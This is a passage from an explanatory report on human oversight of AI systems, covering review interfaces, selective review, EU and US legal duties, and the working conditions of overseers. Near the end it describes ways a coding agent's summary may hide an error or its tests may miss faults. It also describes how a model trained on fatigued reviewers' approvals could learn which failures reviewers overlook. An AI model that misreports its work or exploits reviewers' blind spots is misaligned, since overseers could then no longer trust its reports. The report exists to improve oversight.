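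The training made people rely less on the AI, but not more appropriately. One likely reason is that the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the later ones. People who saw its weaknesses early underestimated it. They may have learned that the AI makes mistakes without learning to recognise them.

Better training would use a realistic share of errors and teach people which kinds of cases the system handles badly. For the CT tool, a radiologist might practise on scans with very small bleeds, where an independent look is most useful. He and colleagues didn't test this more specific training.

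Practice can also change which display works best. When Jain and colleagues tested a more experienced group of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the least certain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered it. A hospital that chooses a display by testing new staff may need to test it again once those staff have gained experience.

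### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Selective review sends people the outputs an AI is least confident about and accepts the rest automatically. It saves time, and it can improve accuracy if people do better than the AI on those cases.

Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. They had people review the sentences with confidence of 62% or less. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority vote of several unaided people was right on 71.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the reviewers also saw quotations.

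These figures also show where the errors went:

| Checker's confidence | Sentences | Wrong verdicts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 62% or less: people review | 280 | about 111 |
| Above 62%: accepted automatically | 1,638 | about 125 |

More than half of the checker's errors never reached a person, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. When reviewers saw quotations, about three quarters of the errors that remained were ones the checker had made with high confidence.

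Sending more sentences to people would not necessarily help. At higher confidence levels the checker was more accurate than the unaided reviewers, so the reviewers would have introduced more errors than they corrected. Checking a random sample of confident outputs would be an inefficient way to find errors, since only about one in 13 was wrong. An organisation could still use such a sample to estimate how many confident errors it was accepting.

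The CT tool would have the same problem. If it misses a small bleed and gives a 2% probability of haemorrhage, the scan will count as an easy case under selective review, and the radiologist will never see the error, however good the display is.

### Choosing a design for the task

When a person can check an answer against a document, the best-supported design shows the relevant passage without a verdict on the answer. For example, if a draft report recommends a second scan within six hours, the radiologist can compare that sentence with the guideline beside it. Highlighting suspected errors can help in a long report by showing where to start, provided the error detector is accurate and the interface makes clear that unmarked sentences may also be wrong.

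Judging first suits cases where the person can examine and interpret the original material. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the tool's result may find a bleed that the tool missed, which passages and highlights would not reveal. But the radiologist has to read every scan in full, so this approach saves little time. The heart-sound trial also shows that an independent first judgment does not guarantee a better final one.

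People cannot check some predictions, such as whether a patient will become violent, before they have to make a decision. Opposing arguments and warnings can make people more hesitant, but hesitation improves decisions only if wrong predictions are common or especially harmful. Selective review is more promising here because it requires past cases with known outcomes rather than verification of each new prediction. Those cases can show whether people are more accurate than the AI when its confidence is low. If they are not, sending them the uncertain cases will add work without reducing errors, and the organisation would do better to gather more information about the patient or postpone the decision.

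## Legal duties and the working conditions of overseers

After choosing a good display, a hospital or bank must still decide who will use it, how much time they get and what they may refuse. The law settles some of these questions but leaves most to management.

### What overseers must be able to do under EU law

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The hospital is the deployer of the CT tool.

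Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability. The article does not require any particular kind of explanation, so a provider could comply without heat maps or Shapley values.

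Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
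- stop the system safely

The first three abilities concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements don't mention time, but an overseer with 30 seconds per scan could reasonably argue that the support is inadequate.

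Article 14 requires correct interpretation, so it is not enough for people to like a display or find it clear. But it sets no minimum error recovery rate and does not expressly require a trial showing that overseers catch errors.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

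### When the duties apply

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review notes that Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a stand-alone use. Medical devices come under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws.

| Situation | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
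|---|---|
| A bank's credit-scoring system (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| A CT tool that is high-risk as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other older systems can stay outside these rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a CT tool before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to delay major redesigns, possibly including ones that would help overseers.

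The duties for the CT tool may also change before they apply. The European Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 for products such as medical devices where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### What the affected person can ask for

Suppose Ben, the rejected applicant with typical debt, wants to know why the lender turned him down. Article 86, reproduced in its current form in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets him ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

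An explanation that satisfies this right may do little to help the loan officer, who has to spot a wrong score before deciding. The bank could tell Ben that he scored 40 when he needed 60, that an officer reviewed the file, and that his debts were the main reason. That might satisfy Article 86, but it would not have helped the officer notice that the model was counting a debt Ben had already repaid. Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a patient has no such right regarding the CT tool if the tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

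It is unclear when the right in Article 86 becomes usable. The postponement does not mention the article's chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Neither Article 86 nor the new timetable covers the months in between, so Ben would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

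*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact, partly because it overlaps with an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

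The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

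The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, could be enough, but a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

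The words "actually applied" make it a legal requirement that explanations be faithful to the model. A list of sensible reasons for refusing credit would not meet this standard if the model had used different ones. A counterfactual explanation is easier to defend because the company can test it.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI output. Whether the GDPR right applies depends partly on how the overseer behaves. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR rules may therefore still apply when a loan officer approves nearly every score.

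### Reasons for credit denials in the United States

The US requirement that lenders give reasons is much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

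The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just qualified. The two methods give different results for Ben. His debt is typical and his income is better than typical, so he does not fall below the average applicant on either factor. The second method gives him a reason he can use, which is that his debts are higher than those of someone who only just qualified on his income.

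Unlike the explanation the EU Court described, the US notice does not have to show how a factor lowered the score or what change would have led to approval. It is therefore more useful for checking for a factual mistake than for planning a new application.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules for many lenders, applied them to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons, and may not simply pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it does not reflect the real one. Circulars only interpret the law, and the Bureau can withdraw guidance at any time, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. Without the circulars, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them.

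### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Someone who understands a decision may be more willing to accept it. A 2026 study of court decisions found that explanations raised people's trust and lowered their intention to appeal. A lower intention to appeal may not mean fewer appeals, but the result matters because appeals can reveal errors that the first overseer missed.

Fewer appeals can be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose a bank rejects 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. The figures in this table are invented.

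| | Wrongly rejected people who appeal (of 20) | Rightly rejected people who appeal (of 80) | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Explanation that helps people judge the decision | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Explanation that only reassures them | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by the same amount and could raise trust equally. The first saves people from hopeless appeals and uncovers two more errors. The second leaves 14 instead of 10 wrongly rejected people without a remedy. It also makes the system look more accurate to the bank, which sees fewer complaints.

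An organisation can check which of these is happening by having independent reviewers look at a random sample of rejections, including ones nobody appealed. Measuring satisfaction or counting appeals would not distinguish between them.

### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies expect of them, yet the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms because a person is supposedly there to correct the mistakes. When something goes wrong, blame can then fall on the front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

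Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify that choice and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

Defenders of oversight can reply that oversight prevents harm even when it is imperfect, and that better design improves it. For example, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs that led people to correct more of the AI's errors.

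Much of this disagreement concerns what would happen without the oversight rule. Suppose a benefits agency's staff make 50 harmful errors a year. An algorithm would make 100, and overseers would catch 30 of those, leaving 70. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, oversight prevents 30 errors. If the algorithm was acceptable only because oversight was promised, the agency ends up with 20 more errors than before. Evidence that overseers catch some errors therefore does not refute Green. The agency has to compare the overseen algorithm with its previous system, which is close to what Green proposes.

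The AI Act addresses part of this criticism by requiring oversight to be effective and by giving duties to providers and deployers as well as the individual overseer. But unless regulators ask for evidence of how many errors overseers catch, a trained person with an override button could become the kind of reassurance Green describes.

### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments on oversight last less than an hour, which is too short for boredom to build up or for people to start wondering whether their work matters. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved.

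The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained mainly about the content of the task, which one called "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". It was repetitive, they could not see whether their comments changed anything, and they had little contact with the students they were supposed to help.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. They had to decide, for example, how much of a solution the assistant should reveal. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The lack of a standard undermines any attempt to measure oversight, because the error recovery rate and d′ have no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as an error. As Faas and colleagues point out, an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team or the provider has to choose the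 standard.

After the first workshop, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter and save conversations, discuss them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

Tutors particularly valued the filter that let them pick more interesting conversations and the page for sharing examples with colleagues. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still did not know whether their comments mattered, because the assistant's behaviour had changed only once. All but one rated the work as connected to other people as before, or less.

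The study covered eight people and about three weeks of the new interface, so it cannot show how large or lasting these effects are. It also did not measure whether the tutors found more faults. The filter could make oversight worse if the dullest conversations contain the most serious errors. A safer arrangement would let reviewers choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

### Time and authority

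How much a display can help depends on staffing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, checking a claim against supporting passages took 2.5 minutes. A reviewer who has to review 80 reports in a seven-hour day has just over five minutes for each, enough to check two claims. If each report contains ten claims, management has effectively decided that most will go unchecked, whatever the interface shows.

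An overseer may have the authority to reject a single output but no way to get a faulty system switched off. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not report the AI's decline, so a hospital should also give staff a simple way to report a suspected pattern and name someone who must respond.

Overriding the system should also take the reviewer no more effort than accepting its output. If a loan officer has to write a justification for every override but can approve a score with one click, the officer has a reason to approve doubtful scores. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of both overrides and approvals would remove that difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who do not benefit when the output is approved.

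### How developers supervise software agents

An AI agent that writes software may edit dozens of files and run many commands before anyone sees a result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used such agents at work. They found that oversight took place at four points:

- **Before the task:** developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
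- **During planning:** they agreed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces.
- **While the agent worked:** they could watch its actions and reasoning, but rarely did.
- **Afterwards:** they reviewed the code, ran tests and asked for corrections.

The developers put much of their effort into planning because it made the later review easier. A small change to one function is easier to check than a change across a whole project. Correcting an agent midway often failed. One developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

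Review was difficult because the developers had not written the code and there was so much of it. Each correction could introduce changes elsewhere, so they had to review everything again. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system. Others gave agents more freedom on prototypes, where mistakes mattered less.

To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. Some are safer than others:

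| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests miss the fault, or the agent wrote poor tests |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | The error is in a detail, or the summary leaves it out |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer does not know enough to notice the error |

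Tests are the best of these because they check what the code does, regardless of how the agent describes it, but their value depends on someone making sure they cover the right cases. The first and third shortcuts assume that the agent's account of its work is faithful. The fourth gives reviewers the least protection where they need it most. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

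Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This is reasonable, since nobody can read everything, but the interviews do not show how many errors each shortcut let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when people gave agents mostly small tasks. Rarely watching the agent work would be riskier with longer tasks.

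### Reviewing a long sequence of actions

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Now suppose a reviewer checks every step, catching 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly objecting to 2% of the correct ones:

- chance that at least one error gets through: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)⁵⁰ ≈ 10%
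- chance of at least one false alarm in a run with no errors: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A reviewer who seems very good on single outputs can still interrupt most of the faultless multi-step runs and miss an error in one run out of ten. Real errors are not independent, because an early mistake often causes later ones. That can make a failure easier to notice, but it can also make each later step look reasonable given the one before.

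When agents ask for permission at every step, people can stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem Mitchell and colleagues describe as approval fatigue. Asking less often helps only if the remaining requests concern the right steps. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting limits within which the agent can act alone, reviewing related actions together, and requiring explicit verification before consequential actions.

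For a refund agent, software could check that the account number matches the customer's record, and a person could review the decision just before the payment goes out. Reviewing the whole log the next day would still help improve the agent, but it might be too late to recover the payment. A later review does less harm for code that is not yet in use, because a developer can usually discard it if it is faulty.

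An agent's actions may each be permissible while their combination is not. For example, an agent might read a confidential file for a good reason and later copy a sentence from it into a public message. An overseer who sees one request at a time would have to remember the first action to recognise the fault in the second.

### Losing the skill to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues make the more troubling claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, yet they must still handle the rare cases that are hardest. A radiologist who mostly confirms the CT tool's results might gradually become worse at finding the small bleeds that the tool misses.

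Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the AI itself. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a tired reviewer may approve an answer because it is fluent and easy to skim. If training treats that approval as a sign of quality, the model will learn to produce more answers like it. It might also learn which failures reviewers tend to miss.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Research on automation has long found that people become less alert when a system seldom needs them. The evidence that newer AI tools erode skills is more preliminary, and much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who reviewed its work. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed system.

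They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that training and experience will fail.

The proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the error recovery rate directly, but a small number of them provides little information about one reviewer. Someone who catches 80% of errors on average would usually catch between 12 and 19 out of 20, so a score of 13 would not prove that their attention had declined. A hospital could pool results across a team, and it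 would have to make sure that no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers who know that management counts missed errors may flag more outputs to protect themselves, so the hospital would need to count false alarms as well.

### When the system is better than the overseer

Even a rested and well-trained overseer may be worse at the task than the system. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in two kinds of case:

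- the AI is right and the person is wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%
- the AI is wrong and the person is right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%

When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right 77% of the time. Overriding it every time would lower accuracy from 95% to 85%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the person should override only when they have evidence, beyond the disagreement itself, that lowers the odds that the AI is right by a factor of at least 3.4. A general feeling that the answer is wrong will rarely be strong enough.

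Experiments show a similar pattern. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The overseer can still contribute by checking something narrower than the whole answer, which can take less skill than doing the task. A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the model may know for certain that the model used the wrong person's record. A programmer who could not have written an agent's code may still be able to test whether the code deletes customer data.

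Where no such check exists, reviewing outputs one at a time adds little. The organisation has to rely more on limits set in advance and on outcomes that become known later. For instance, a hospital could record every disagreement between its radiologists and the CT tool, then use follow-up scans to find out which was right. If the radiologists were right mainly about patients with recent surgery, the hospital can ask them to override the tool in those cases and defer to it more often elsewhere.
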